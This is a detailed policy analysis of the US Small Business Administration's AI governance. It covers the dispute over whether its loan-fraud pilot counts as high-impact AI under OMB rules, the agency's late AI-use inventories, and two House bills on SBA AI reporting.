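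OMB says a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. To argue that the loan-fraud pilot was not high-impact, the SBA would therefore have to show what its human reviewers rely on, not just that they are involved.

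### The list of presumed uses

OMB lists 15 categories of AI that it presumes to be high-impact, from traffic control to the hiring of federal staff. One category covers government services and benefits. It includes decisions on loan applications and continued eligibility for benefits, penalties connected with benefits, and "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services."

That seems to describe the SBA's pilot. The same category counts loans among "critical federal services, processes, and benefits," and the SBA itself made the disaster loans. Both facts weigh against an objection a manager might raise, that a Paycheck Protection Program loan was not a government service because it came from a private lender. A separate category covers law enforcement, including the identification of criminal suspects, and could apply if the SBA used the model to choose which names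 to give prosecutors.

The wording gives the managers one possible argument that the pilot was not high-impact. In the main text, OMB says that uses in the listed categories are "automatically presumed to be high-impact," but its introduction to the list refers to AI that "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action." Read strictly, the introduction means that the presumption applies only after someone shows the model is a principal basis, which would leave the presumption with very little effect. Presuming that listed uses are high-impact without that showing fits better with the rest of the memorandum, because OMB requires a written explanation from any agency that thinks a listed use falls outside the definition.

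M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also listed kinds of AI that agencies had to presume affected people's rights or safety. The SBA had therefore worked under a similar system for about a year before M-25-21 came out in 2025.

### How an agency rebuts the presumption

An agency can decide that a listed use is not high-impact. An appropriate official must document the decision and send it to the chief AI officer (Hartley Caldwell at the SBA). The chief AI officer must keep a central record of these decisions and give them to OMB on request, and can reverse them at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each decision with its justification, or state publicly that it has made none.

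This burden is light. OMB sets no minimum length or standard of proof, and the official does not need the chief AI officer's approval first. A page explaining the model's output and how investigators use it might have been enough.

The SBA's managers told OIG staff their view in conversation. Bracken's account of the advisory mentions no written decision, and the OIG found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact AI. If the managers only stated their view in conversation, they did not rebut the presumption, however good their reasons were.

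### Pilots, waivers and the deadline

Even a high-impact pilot can be exempt from OMB's safeguards, which it calls minimum risk management practices. The pilot must meet four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
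- The agency still applies the safeguards where practicable.

Letting people opt out makes little sense for fraud detection, since those committing fraud would be the first to do so, but the condition applies only "where possible". Whether Caldwell certified the pilot matters more. The SBA left the pilot off its public list of AI uses, which makes certification less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an agency could certify a pilot and forget to list it.

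The exemption releases a pilot from the safeguards but does not change whether its use is high-impact. The managers could have accepted the OIG's classification and argued that the pilot was exempt. That position would have been easier to defend while the pilot was small.

The chief AI officer can also waive one or more safeguards for a particular system after assessing its risks in writing. The officer must conclude that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." For example, the SBA might argue that seeking public comment on a fraud model's design would teach people how to evade it. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid.

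OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the safeguards in place for their high-impact uses. By the same date, agencies had to publish their waivers and their decisions that listed uses were not high-impact. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

### The pilot and the Palantir contracts

The OIG believes the unlisted pilot "falls under OMB's definition of a high-impact use," according to a passage Bracken quotes. The managers disagreed, although the OIG pointed out that the model "would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent."

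In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analytics company that works widely for the US government. Federal spending records listed the work as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp" and gave a projected end date of 4 April, one day after OMB's deadline for the safeguards. FedScoop's *SBA turns to Palantir after Minnesota fraud allegations spark national probe* called it Palantir's first public agreement with the agency. Palantir's Foundry platform combines data from separate sources and includes a tool that tracks the steps of an investigation and automatically sorts alerts by risk. These are features of the general product, and the SBA may not use all of them.

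On 14 July the SBA (2026) announced a "new phase" of the work. It said the arrangement "formalizes the Fraud Prevention Pilot Program" it had launched earlier in the year with Palantir's software. The agency planned to use the software to analyse large datasets, flag anomalies, find signs of coordinated schemes and speed up investigations.

Bracken, writing for the trade publication FedScoop, connects Palantir to the OIG's finding by describing the January contract immediately after the unlisted pilot. The passages he quotes from the advisory do not name a vendor. The contract and the pilot are probably part of the same project, because their names and aims are very similar and it would be odd for a small agency to run two separate AI pilots on pandemic loan fraud at the same time.

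The fraud pilot that SBA officials described to GAO in the spring may be the same pilot, but their description is too general to assume so. They said it tested AI's ability "to report fraud using certain SBA program data sets," which could mean pandemic loans or something else. GAO did not name a vendor.

The SBA's July announcement also gave figures for the borrowers it had suspended. The last column shows the average suspected fraud per borrower.

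| State | Borrowers suspended | Suspected fraud | Average per borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 112,000 | $8.6 billion | $77,000 |
| Ohio | 27,000 | $1.1 billion | $41,000 |
| Wisconsin | 7,800 | $375 million | $48,000 |
| Minnesota | 6,900 | $400 million | $58,000 |
| Maine | 1,500 | $93 million | $62,000 |

Suspended borrowers cannot get new small business or disaster loans from the SBA. They also lose access to other programmes, including 8(a), which helps disadvantaged firms win federal contracts. Separately, the SBA referred more than 560,000 borrowers with $22 billion in loans to the Treasury for collection.

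AI did not necessarily select all these people as suspects. The SBA announced the Minnesota suspensions a few days before the Palantir contract became public, so it could evidently find borrowers to suspend by other means. Its July announcement does not attribute any of the suspensions to Palantir's software. Still, the figures show what can happen to a borrower once the SBA suspects fraud.

### Is a flag a "principal basis" for action?

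Most of the definition is easy to apply to the pilot. The SBA describes the Palantir software as using AI, and the OIG calls the system described in its advisory a model. The output is a flag on a loan. If the SBA then suspends the borrower, the effect on their access to credit and government programmes is clearly significant. A referral to the Treasury could also be serious, because the government might then try to collect the money.

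It is less clear whether opening an investigation affects a borrower enough to count as high-impact. An honest borrower might never hear about a file that an investigator closed after ten minutes. If a flag led only to an investigation, the managers would have a good argument that the effect was too small.

The dispute therefore comes down to whether the flag is a principal basis for a suspension, a referral or a similar action.

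The managers can compare the model to a tip line. A neighbour's tip may start an investigation, but it would not be a principal basis for a conviction. Investigators still have to check bank records, payroll and tax filings. In its July announcement, the SBA similarly said the software will "surface data and leads."

Investigators also have a practical reason not to rely on flags alone. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), an earlier analysis found signs of possible fraud for more than 3.7 million of 13.4 million recipients of pandemic aid. GAO stressed that such signs are not proof. If the SBA had acted against everyone with a warning sign, it would have punished many honest businesses.

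The managers could add that a broad reading of "principal basis" would make almost any investigative search tool high-impact. OMB told agencies to keep their requirements to the minimum needed for trustworthy use. Months of paperwork could also help people who did steal from the programmes avoid prosecution, since the deadline for prosecuting them is getting closer.

The tip-line comparison is weaker when there are millions of loans, because investigators cannot examine them all and the model may largely determine who comes under suspicion. A borrower it flags may lose access to SBA programmes while an unflagged borrower with a similar loan faces no action.

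The SBA can also suspend a borrower without proving fraud in court, and it has done so to more than 150,000 borrowers. If reviewers had spent an hour on each, the work would have taken about 75 people a full year. The agency may have found the staff or contractors for that. But if it reviewed files faster, or in large groups, reviewers would have had less chance to look beyond whatever first raised suspicion.

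Reviewers may also trust a computer too readily (automation bias). GAO's outside experts warned about this when discussing AI for federal research grants, and it could also happen with loans. A reviewer who sees a high risk score may look for evidence that confirms it. The model could then be a principal basis for the decision even though a person signed the form.

A flag can affect a borrower before anyone reviews it. In February 2025, the SBA OIG (2025) described a code that the agency put on Paycheck Protection Program loans when lenders reported possible fraud. The code was supposed to block further actions on the loan. Those reports came from lenders rather than AI, but if the new model's flags trigger a similar block, they will also affect borrowers immediately.

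A few facts about how the SBA uses the model would go a long way towards settling the matter:

| Question | Answer that favours the OIG | Answer that favours the managers |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when the model flags a loan? | The SBA blocks the loan or suspends the borrower | Nothing until an investigator acts |
| What do reviewers look at? | Mostly the flag and the data behind it | New evidence, such as bank records |
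| How often do they reject a flag? | Almost never | Often |
| When can the borrower respond? | After the suspension | Before it |

A low rejection rate might only mean that the model is very accurate, so the SBA would also have to check a sample of reviewers' decisions. The evidence reviewers look at is probably the most informative of the four. If they build a case from new evidence and would drop it without that evidence, the flag is just a lead.

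Neither the SBA's announcement nor Bracken's article answers these questions, so it is unclear whether the pilot meets the definition. The presumption is useful here because it requires the agency, which knows how its model works, to explain why the safeguards should not apply. Until the SBA did that, it should have treated the pilot as high-impact.

A high-impact classification might have changed little at first, because the SBA could have claimed the exemption for pilots if Caldwell had certified a small, short trial. If the OIG's pilot and the Palantir project are the same, the July expansion makes that exemption much harder to claim, since an agency can hardly call a pilot limited in scale and duration once it has formalised and expanded it. FedScoop's *SBA enters ‘new phase’ with Palantir on anti-fraud efforts* noted that the work would continue past the original contract's projected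 end.

### A hypothetical million loans

A made-up example shows why the classification matters. None of these figures describes the SBA's actual model.

Suppose an agency checks 1,000,000 loans, each to a different borrower, and 5% of them are fraudulent. Its tool flags 90% of the fraudulent loans and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent loans | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
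| Honest loans | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
| All loans | 92,500 | 907,500 | 1,000,000 |

Slightly more than half of the loans the tool flags are legitimate. Legitimate loans outnumber fraudulent ones 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

The tool could still be very useful for deciding which files to open first. An investigator who picked loans at random would find fraud in one file out of 20, while one who used the tool would find it in almost one out of two. But a flag from the tool would be a terrible reason to suspend someone, because more than half of the flagged files would contain no fraud.

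The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fraud is, and the SBA and its inspector general have disagreed about how common it was in the real programmes. In June 2023 the OIG estimated more than $200 billion in potential fraud, about 17% of the money. The SBA put likely fraud at about $36 billion, or roughly 3%. These are shares of money rather than of loans, and the two offices were not measuring quite the same thing. But if 17% of the hypothetical loans were fraudulent, about 79% of the flags would be correct, compared with about 36% if 3% were fraudulent.

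The SBA's current leaders have moved much closer to the OIG's figure. In the July announcement, Administrator Kelly Loeffler said abuse accounted for as much as 20% of pandemic aid. An agency that believes fraud is this common will expect most flags to be right. If the SBA's earlier, lower estimate was closer to the truth, the agency could be badly overconfident in those flags.

Human review can reduce the harm, depending on how well people do it. If reviewers cleared 90% of the honest borrowers whom the tool flagged, 4,750 would still face action. If they trusted the tool too much and cleared only half, 23,750 would.

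### What the safeguards would do for honest borrowers

OMB requires seven safeguards for high-impact AI. The last column applies each one to the hypothetical example.

| Safeguard | What the agency must do | How it could help an honest borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the AI in a way that reflects real conditions and plan how to reduce the risks | The agency learns about the 5% false-flag rate before it suspends anyone |
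| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects and costs, and get an independent review | An official must sign to accept the risk of 47,500 wrong flags |
| Ongoing monitoring | Keep checking for harm and for changes in performance, where feasible | Staff can notice if the error rate rises when they add loans from another state |
| Staff training | Teach the people who use the AI to interpret its output | Reviewers know that about half of the flags are wrong |
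| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe | The system can prevent a suspension until a person has checked the evidence |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | The borrower can send in payroll records and clear their name |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Lenders and borrowers can report a mistake that keeps recurring |

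Testing is probably the most valuable of these, because the agency can do it before anyone gets hurt. But it requires loans already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. The SBA could ask investigators to thoroughly examine a random sample of loans, including some that the model did not flag, and compare their findings with the model's flags. Without the unflagged loans, the agency could not tell how much fraud the model missed.

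OMB told agencies that can't see inside a vendor's model to test it by asking the AI questions and observing the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Palantir's ownership of its software would therefore not excuse the SBA from testing.

In April 2026 the Justice Department invited data miners who file fraud lawsuits on the government's behalf to explain "why and how their data signals reliably correlate to fraud," according to the law firm Goodwin's *SBA Analytics Initiative May Accelerate Pandemic-Era Relief Fraud Enforcement* (2026). It would be reasonable to expect the SBA to explain the same about its own model.

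OMB requires the impact assessment to be reviewed by someone inside the agency who did not help develop the AI, and the official who accepts the risk must see that reviewer's comments. The assessment must also compare the AI with the agency's existing process. For example, if the SBA's older checks flagged 10% of honest borrowers, a model that flagged 5% might be worth using despite its mistakes.

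Appeals matter most to borrowers who have already lost something. A restaurant owner whose building floods while they are under suspension cannot get an SBA disaster loan. If the suspension was a mistake and the agency takes six months to correct it, the restaurant may have closed by then. OMB asks for "timely" review but sets no deadline, and it lets agencies adapt an existing appeals process.

OMB's safeguards also set no maximum error rate, so an agency could document that half of its flags were wrong and use the tool anyway. Phrases such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate" leave plenty of room for weak compliance. The safeguards would still require the SBA to find out how many honest borrowers its model flags and to have a named official approve its use.

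### The SBA's earlier tool for pandemic loans

In its March 2025 report, GAO examined the machine learning tool that the SBA had used on pandemic loans and later dropped.

In August 2020 the SBA began rechecking the 5.1 million Paycheck Protection Program loans from the first round of lending. The automated checks raised at least one alert on about 2 million of them, far too many for staff to review quickly. According to GAO, the SBA's contractor introduced the tool that November to help sort them, though a later GAO report dates its adoption to 2021.

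The contractor used the tool to recommend that the SBA forgive about 92,000 loans without a manual review, even though each had a fraud-related alert. SBA officials said this reduced false alarms and let staff concentrate on riskier loans.

GAO accepted that the agency had to set priorities. But it warned that some of the 92,000 loans could have been fraudulent, and nobody looked at them again. It also questioned how the SBA had set the thresholds under which certain alerts stopped triggering a review. The tool worked on loans the government had already funded, so it could not have stopped the money from going out.

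The SBA used this tool before M-25-21 existed. The tool's output was the reason for skipping a manual review, which looks more like a principal basis for a decision than a lead from the new pilot does. OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers more than harmful effects, so an agency that used such a tool today would have to consider whether it was high-impact.

In June 2023, the SBA promoted the tool as "first of its kind artificial intelligence." Officials later told GAO that they no longer considered it AI, although federal law defines machine learning as a type of AI. If the SBA took the same view of a new model, it would never assess whether the model was high-impact.

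Human reviewers also made mistakes. The OIG sampled 176 Paycheck Protection Program loans that matched records in the Treasury's Do Not Pay databases, which help agencies avoid improper payments. It found that the SBA had properly resolved 84 and wrongly cleared 92. Reviewers under pressure to show "zero tolerance" of fraud might instead wrongly flag legitimate loans.

The SBA sent its inspector general almost 3 million referrals of suspected fraud in COVID-19 disaster loans and grants, based on automated screening and manual reviews. OIG officials told GAO that they could not act on about 2 million of them because the referrals lacked important details, duplicated others or contained errors. GAO recommended that the SBA and the OIG agree on what a referral should contain and how to send it, and the SBA accepted the recommendation.

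## Why did the SBA publish no list of its AI uses until March 2026?

SBA officials told GAO that they published no lists for 2021 to 2023 because they thought they had nothing to report. In 2024 the agency compiled a list of 21 uses but never published it, and officials could not tell GAO why. The first public list, with seven uses, appeared on 12 March 2026, 43 days after the deadline. The underlying problem was that the SBA had no lasting arrangement for who would compile and publish the list.

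### What an agency must list

OMB sets the detailed rules. For the SBA's first public list, they were in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which applies to every agency except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. An agency must list a use of AI at any of four stages:

| Stage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or acquiring the AI |
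| Pilot | The agency is testing it on a limited scale |
| Deployed | The agency has authorised it or is using it in its work |
| Retired | The agency listed it the year before and has since stopped |

An agency lists a retired use once and can then drop it. Agencies list AI whether they built it or bought it, and whether it is a separate product or part of a larger system. OMB tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure about it.

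Agencies do not have to list national security systems or most basic and applied research. But they must list a research project if they aim to build something for their own use, or if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals.

OMB has simpler reporting rules for everyday commercial tools. It names 20 common tasks, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and sorting help desk tickets, and an agency can report each task once for all its offices in a second, "consolidated" list. A high-impact use always needs its own entry in the main list, even if it relies on an ordinary commercial product.

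In the main list, the agency describes the problem the AI is meant to solve, its output and the data behind it. It also names any vendor and states whether the AI involves personal information and whether the use is high-impact. For high-impact uses already in full operation, the agency must also answer nine OMB questions about safeguards, including testing and appeals. Pilots are exempt from these questions, so a borrower could learn from a pilot's entry that the SBA was testing a fraud model but not whether anyone had measured the model's errors.

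The agency sends its lists to OMB and then posts them on its website. It can withhold a use, or some details of one, if publishing them would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. OMB doesn't let an agency leave out a use on the grounds that the public never sees it, to avoid embarrassment, or to hide inefficiency, a violation of law or an administrative error. An agency with no AI must tell OMB and post a notice saying so.

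The lists were originally meant to improve transparency, help agencies coordinate and inform AI policy, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. An agency that wants a tool for checking grant applications can see whether another already has one. Companies can see what agencies are trying out, and borrowers can find out that software may be examining their loans.

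OMB first told agencies to post their 2025 lists by 2 December. It moved the date to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The guidance was available online in earlier years, but this time FedScoop had to obtain a copy itself. Without the guidance online, it was harder for the public to know when a list was overdue.

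### How GAO examined the SBA

GAO published its report on 4 May 2026. Velázquez and Scholten, the senior Democrats on the House small business committee and its innovation subcommittee, had requested it. Most of the report is about how AI might help agencies find small contractors, review research proposals, detect fraud and draft reports. The outside experts GAO consulted said AI might save staff time but warned of inaccurate output, data leaks and too much trust in the software.

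To examine the SBA's own reporting, GAO read the agency's policies, interviewed its officials and obtained the internal 2024 list. It then compared the SBA's actions with the Advancing American AI Act, OMB's instructions and the federal standards for internal control, which cover how agencies should assign and document responsibility.

The audit may have prompted the SBA to publish its first list. The audit began in September 2024, before the SBA missed that year's deadline, and the list came out less than eight weeks before GAO's report. However, officials had already told GAO in September 2025 that they intended to meet OMB's next deadlines.

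GAO concluded that the SBA had "not consistently" met the requirements. Its one recommendation was that the administrator should ensure that the chief information officer establishes policies and procedures for the list, defines who does what, and documents the key decisions and how staff carry out the procedures. The SBA agreed and had no comments on the draft.

### 2021 to 2023: a mistaken zero

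In a 2023 review of early AI lists from across the government, GAO recorded the SBA as having no AI. Federal News Network reported that the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also said they had none. Other agencies had reported 1,241 uses in total.

The SBA's answer was wrong because the agency was using its machine learning tool on pandemic loans at the time. Officials later told GAO that they had not asked about AI outside the Office of the Chief Information Officer. This was a serious gap, since a lending office can acquire AI through a contractor without the technology staff considering it theirs.

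The SBA may also have omitted GovCon Match, a public tool it once ran that used machine learning to match small businesses with agencies that needed their goods or services. GAO mentions the tool but does not give its dates or call it a missed entry. If the SBA was running it in those years, it probably belonged on the list.

A narrow search is a believable explanation for 2021 and 2022, when many agencies were still working out what to report. GAO also found incomplete entries in other agencies' early lists. The explanation is less convincing for 2023, because the SBA publicly promoted its loan tool as AI in June of that year and the technology office could have learned of it from that publicity.

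### 2024: 21 uses on an unpublished list

In 2024 the SBA used a new central form to extend its search to every office, and it went from reporting no AI uses to listing 21 internally. Some of those uses may have been new that year, but the increase suggests that the SBA had missed more than one tool in its earlier searches.

The SBA then announced on its web page *AI inventory* (2024), last updated on 9 December, that its list "will be available at the end of December 2024," but it never published that list.

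SBA officials could not tell GAO why the agency had not published its list of AI uses, whether it had sent the list to OMB, or whether any SBA policy governed the process, because the staff involved had left and there were no records of their decisions.

The same office had published its Biden-era compliance plan that autumn, soon after telling FedScoop that the plan would be online "imminently." So the agency knew about OMB's AI requirements and could meet at least one of them.

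One possible reason for the difference is that a few people can write a plan, while a list needs answers from every office and someone willing to approve them. The SBA may have had doubts about some of the 21 entries, or the work may have stalled over the holidays, but nobody can tell which without records.

The change of president is a weak explanation for this failure. The SBA had promised the list for the end of December, about three weeks before President Trump took office. The new administration also kept the requirement to publish one.

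### March 2025: the pause

The March 2025 pause gave the SBA time to check its AI uses against the new executive orders and the priorities of its new chief information officer and chief AI officer. The chief information officer's job also changed hands several times early in the administration before Caldwell took it, as FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* noted.

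Officials told GAO that, as of that month, each of the 21 uses had been decommissioned, paused or never deployed. The public therefore could not see the list while any of those uses were active.

The 2024 failure also seems to have reduced what the SBA had to disclose the following year. OMB defines a retired use as one the agency reported in its previous list. If the SBA never submitted its 2024 list, the uses it had since abandoned did not fit that definition, and it could arguably leave them out. GAO describes the rule more broadly, as covering any use an agency stopped within the past year. That reading suits the purpose of the lists better, because under the narrower one an agency could skip a year and never have to account for the uses it dropped.

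Leaving out the uses that the SBA had only paused is harder to justify, because a paused tool still exists and the agency may restart it. OMB has no separate stage for paused uses, but its advice to include doubtful cases suggests they should be listed. All seven uses on the SBA's first public list began after the pause, so the 21 older uses appear to be missing.

The pause did not excuse the SBA from publishing a list, because the agency started new pilots and pre-pilot projects during it. Officials considered the pause intact because these projects had no end users. That would be a poor test for whether a project belongs on the list, since many projects have no end users until shortly before launch, though it may be a sensible way to define a pause. To its credit, the SBA did list the seven projects.

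In February 2026, after the deadline had passed, SBA officials told GAO that they were still working out how to fill the roles responsible for collecting and reporting AI uses. The SBA published the list the next month, but officials told GAO that the agency had no policies or procedures to ensure that it met the reporting requirements.

### What the SBA published

The SBA (2026) released its main list as an Excel file. OMB had asked for a CSV file, a simpler format that makes it easier to combine lists from different agencies. Using the wrong format was much less serious than publishing six weeks late.

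The SBA started the last of its seven IT and cybersecurity projects in December 2025, so it had at least kept its list of AI uses current through the end of the year. It may also have disclosed more than it had to, because OMB's list of 20 everyday tasks includes managing security controls and sorting help desk tickets. Some of the seven projects might have qualified for the lighter procedure if they used commercial products.

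OMB requires agencies to state whether each AI use is high-impact. None of the seven uses seems likely to qualify, given their subjects and lack of end users. But the SBA had no process for deciding which uses were high-impact, so its answers in March probably depended on the judgement of whoever filled in the form.

The SBA published its consolidated list of commercial tools at the same time. SBA's *AI inventory* (2026) says the list contains "estimated license counts" for categories of use across the agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over workplace safety penalties, has a list of the same kind. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) states that the commission used Microsoft 365 to edit images and other public materials and had between 1 and 100 licences or users. The commission answered "no" for scheduling meetings and sorting emails.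 These entries show roughly how widespread a tool is, but not which offices use it or what data they enter.

The SBA's licence counts also suggest that its pause on "all" AI did not fully cover the AI features of ordinary office software. Staff may have held licences without using them, but if they did use them, the SBA's lack of a generative AI policy mattered even while its larger projects were on hold.

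### Did the fraud pilot belong on the 2025 list?

The SBA has a possible defence for leaving the pandemic loan-fraud pilot off its list. It says its pilot with Palantir's software began in early 2026, after the list was due at OMB on 22 December 2025. If that was the pilot the OIG meant, an official could have thought it belonged on the next year's list.

OMB counts a use from the moment an agency starts to acquire it, which weakens that defence. An agency normally spends some time choosing a product before it signs a contract, so the SBA may already have been acquiring the software in December. It had signed the contract by the time it published its list in March. OMB encourages agencies to keep their public lists current, and it required any updates needed to show that they had met the April 2026 deadline for high-impact safeguards.

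If the pilot was high-impact, as the OIG believes, the SBA should have added it to the list by April at the latest. If it was not, and the SBA only began acquiring the software in January, the agency may not have missed a firm deadline. But the list would still have been out of date when the SBA published it, and the agency could have fixed that by adding one row.

### How well do the explanations hold up?

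The SBA's best-supported explanation is that its search was narrow. This accounts for a known omission, and the agency found many more uses once it asked every office.

Lost records and staff departures explain why officials could not answer GAO's questions, but they do not show why the SBA failed to publish its list in December 2024. Somebody was still working on the list when the agency updated its web page that month. The departures may have caused the failure if they happened in the next few weeks, but GAO does not give the dates.

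Changes of policy and leadership could account for some of the delay in 2025 and early 2026. New officials had to learn what AI the agency was using, and OMB didn't issue its guidance until June 2025. But the SBA then had about seven months to describe only seven uses before the January deadline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had also once reported no AI, was among the first agencies to post a list for 2025.

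Lack of time is not a good excuse either. OMB's form has 23 basic fields, many of them multiple choice. If each entry took two hours, one person could have described the seven pilots in two working days and all 21 earlier uses in just over a week. Finding the uses and getting approval would have taken longer, but a clear procedure makes those tasks easier.

There is little sign that the SBA was deliberately hiding its AI. It publicised the pandemic loan tool in 2023 and the Palantir work in 2026, and GAO did not accuse it of concealment. Because the records are missing, nobody can entirely rule out a deliberate decision to withhold the 2024 list, but neglect explains the whole history more easily.

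GAO's recommendation fits that diagnosis. If the SBA names the people responsible and documents what they do, it should still be able to explain its actions after the next resignation. But the published list could still be incomplete if offices don't report their AI uses. The OIG's recommendation on collecting that information addresses this gap, so the SBA needs to carry out both recommendations.

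### Why one missing entry matters

The SBA's published list in the spring of 2026 left out the fraud pilot. None of its seven entries involved borrowers, so an auditor who relied on the list would have been reassured and could have missed the pilot.

The lack of a published list also made it harder for outsiders to check how the SBA applied the high-impact rules. Around the April deadline, FedScoop noticed that several agencies had changed their lists, and that some had removed the high-impact label from particular uses. Reporters could question those changes because the uses were already public. The SBA's managers also decided that a sensitive use was not high-impact, but the public had no entry to look up, so it learned of the disagreement only from the OIG's advisory.

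A gap in one year also makes later years harder to check. OMB asks agencies to give each use a permanent identifier, so that people can follow it from pilot to retirement even if its name changes. The SBA's 21 earlier uses never entered the public record. If the agency revived one of them under a new name, an outsider could not know that it had already tried the tool and stopped, or ask what had gone wrong.

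Mistakes in an agency's list can also affect people outside the agency. Congress and other agencies use the lists to find out which agencies are using AI and for what. For several years, anyone looking for federal experience with AI in small business lending would have found nothing from the SBA, although it had used machine learning on a very large loan programme and others could have learned from its mistakes. The effect on OMB's government-wide total is small, since the combined lists reached about 3,600 uses for 2025 and seven uses or 21 would hardly change that number.

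## What would the bills in Congress add?

Two House bills address the SBA's reporting on AI. H.R. 8881 would require the agency to report to Congress every year on how it uses AI. H.R. 8664 would require the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendation about the agency's list of AI uses and to send Congress a plan for doing so.

H.R. 8881 would add more because it would create a permanent duty to the two committees that oversee the SBA. But neither bill would require the agency to convene a governance board, publish an AI strategy or write a generative AI policy. Both will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

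| | H.R. 8881 | H.R. 8664 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Brad Finstad (Republican, Minnesota) and George Latimer (Democrat, New York) | Hillary Scholten (Democrat, Michigan) |
| Introduced | 19 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 |
| House Small Business Committee | Approved unanimously on 20 May | No vote by late June |
| Full House | Passed by voice vote on 23 June | No vote by late June |
| Senate | Pending in mid-July | No matching bill by late June |

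H.R. 8881 is probably still waiting in the Senate; the political news service Legis1 reported its July status. LegiPlex's tracking page *US Federal House Bill HB8664* (2026) showed no action in June on H.R. 8664 beyond its referral to the committee.

### H.R. 8881: a yearly report

H.R. 8881, the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give the SBA 90 days after enactment to send its first report to the small business committees of the House and Senate. Each report would have to cover:

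- the SBA's use of AI and machine learning
- the benefits and risks for its work, including the risk that AI impedes its operations
- what the administrator can do to identify, evaluate and manage those benefits and risks

The last item includes explaining how the agency can keep people involved in important decisions that AI informs. The administrator would also have to explain how the SBA can tell which tasks AI performs reliably, which tool suits a task, and whether a tool meets a real need and is worth adopting. The administrator would have to brief both committees within 30 days of each report.

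H.R. 8881 names machine learning as well as AI. SBA officials told GAO that they no longer considered their old loan-fraud tool to be AI, but under the bill they would have had to report it anyway.

H.R. 8881's wording on human involvement is also broader than OMB's, because it covers important decisions "informed by" an AI recommendation. OMB requires human oversight only for high-impact AI, so the SBA can avoid that duty if a model's output is not a principal basis for a decision. Under the bill, suspending a borrower after a model flagged the loan would probably be covered, even if the investigator relied mainly on bank records.

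Other parts of the bill are weaker. The SBA would have to explain how it "can" keep people involved, rather than how it does, so it could satisfy the bill's wording with a general essay on good practice. The committee's chairman, Roger Williams, however, told the House that the agency would have to explain how it "maintains human involvement," according to the Congressional Record (2026).

The bill also leaves unclear whether a pilot counts as "use." The Advancing American AI Act, the 2022 law behind the yearly lists, covers planned uses as well as current ones. SBA officials did not think projects without end users broke their pause on AI. By the same reasoning, they could leave pilots out of the report.

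### H.R. 8664: a plan within 45 days

Scholten had helped request GAO's report, and she introduced her bill the day the report came out. H.R. 8664, the *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would require the administrator to carry out GAO's recommendation through the chief information officer. Within 45 days of enactment, the SBA would have to send the same two committees a plan that lists each step and its completion date.

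The SBA's new procedures would have to define who collects, summarises and publishes its AI uses, and provide for a record of key decisions. These requirements closely follow GAO's recommendation, which the SBA has already accepted, so the bill would mainly add legal force and a timetable. The 45-day deadline applies only to the plan, and the SBA would choose its own dates for finishing the work.

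Section 720 of title 31 of the US Code already requires agencies to tell Congress in writing what they have done or plan to do about GAO's recommendations. They have 180 days from the date of GAO's report, so the deadline in this case was 31 October 2026. H.R. 8664 would require a more detailed answer.

### How the bills compare with existing duties

| Duty in the bill | What the SBA must already do | What would be new |
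|---|---|---|
| Yearly report on AI use (H.R. 8881) | Send a list to OMB and publish it every year | A report to the small business committees, with no end date |
| Benefits and risks (H.R. 8881) | Assess each high-impact use and cover risk management in the AI strategy | A yearly account of all its AI |
| Human involvement (H.R. 8881) | Provide human oversight of high-impact AI | An explanation covering every important decision that AI informs |
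| Choice of tasks and tools (H.R. 8881) | Describe its most important uses in the AI strategy | A yearly explanation of how it can judge whether a tool is worth adopting |
| Briefing (H.R. 8881) | Nothing comparable | A yearly chance for the committees to ask questions |
| GAO's recommendation (H.R. 8664) | Nothing binding, though the SBA agreed to it | A legal duty to carry it out |
| Plan within 45 days (H.R. 8664) | Send Congress a written statement within 180 days of GAO's report | A completion date for each step |

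Neither bill would require the SBA to publish what it sends to Congress. The committees could release the documents, but a borrower who wanted to know whether the SBA was using AI to look for fraud would still depend on the public list.

### The statutory duty to publish a list will soon expire

The public list has a firm statutory basis for only about another year. The Advancing American AI Act, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section, directs OMB to start requiring the lists within 60 days of 23 December 2022 and "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years." GAO interprets this as lasting through 2027.

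The end date could be 23 December 2027, five years from enactment, or 21 February 2028, five years from the end of the 60 days. Congress stated plainly that two other provisions of the act expire five years after enactment. It used different words for the lists, which slightly favours the later date.

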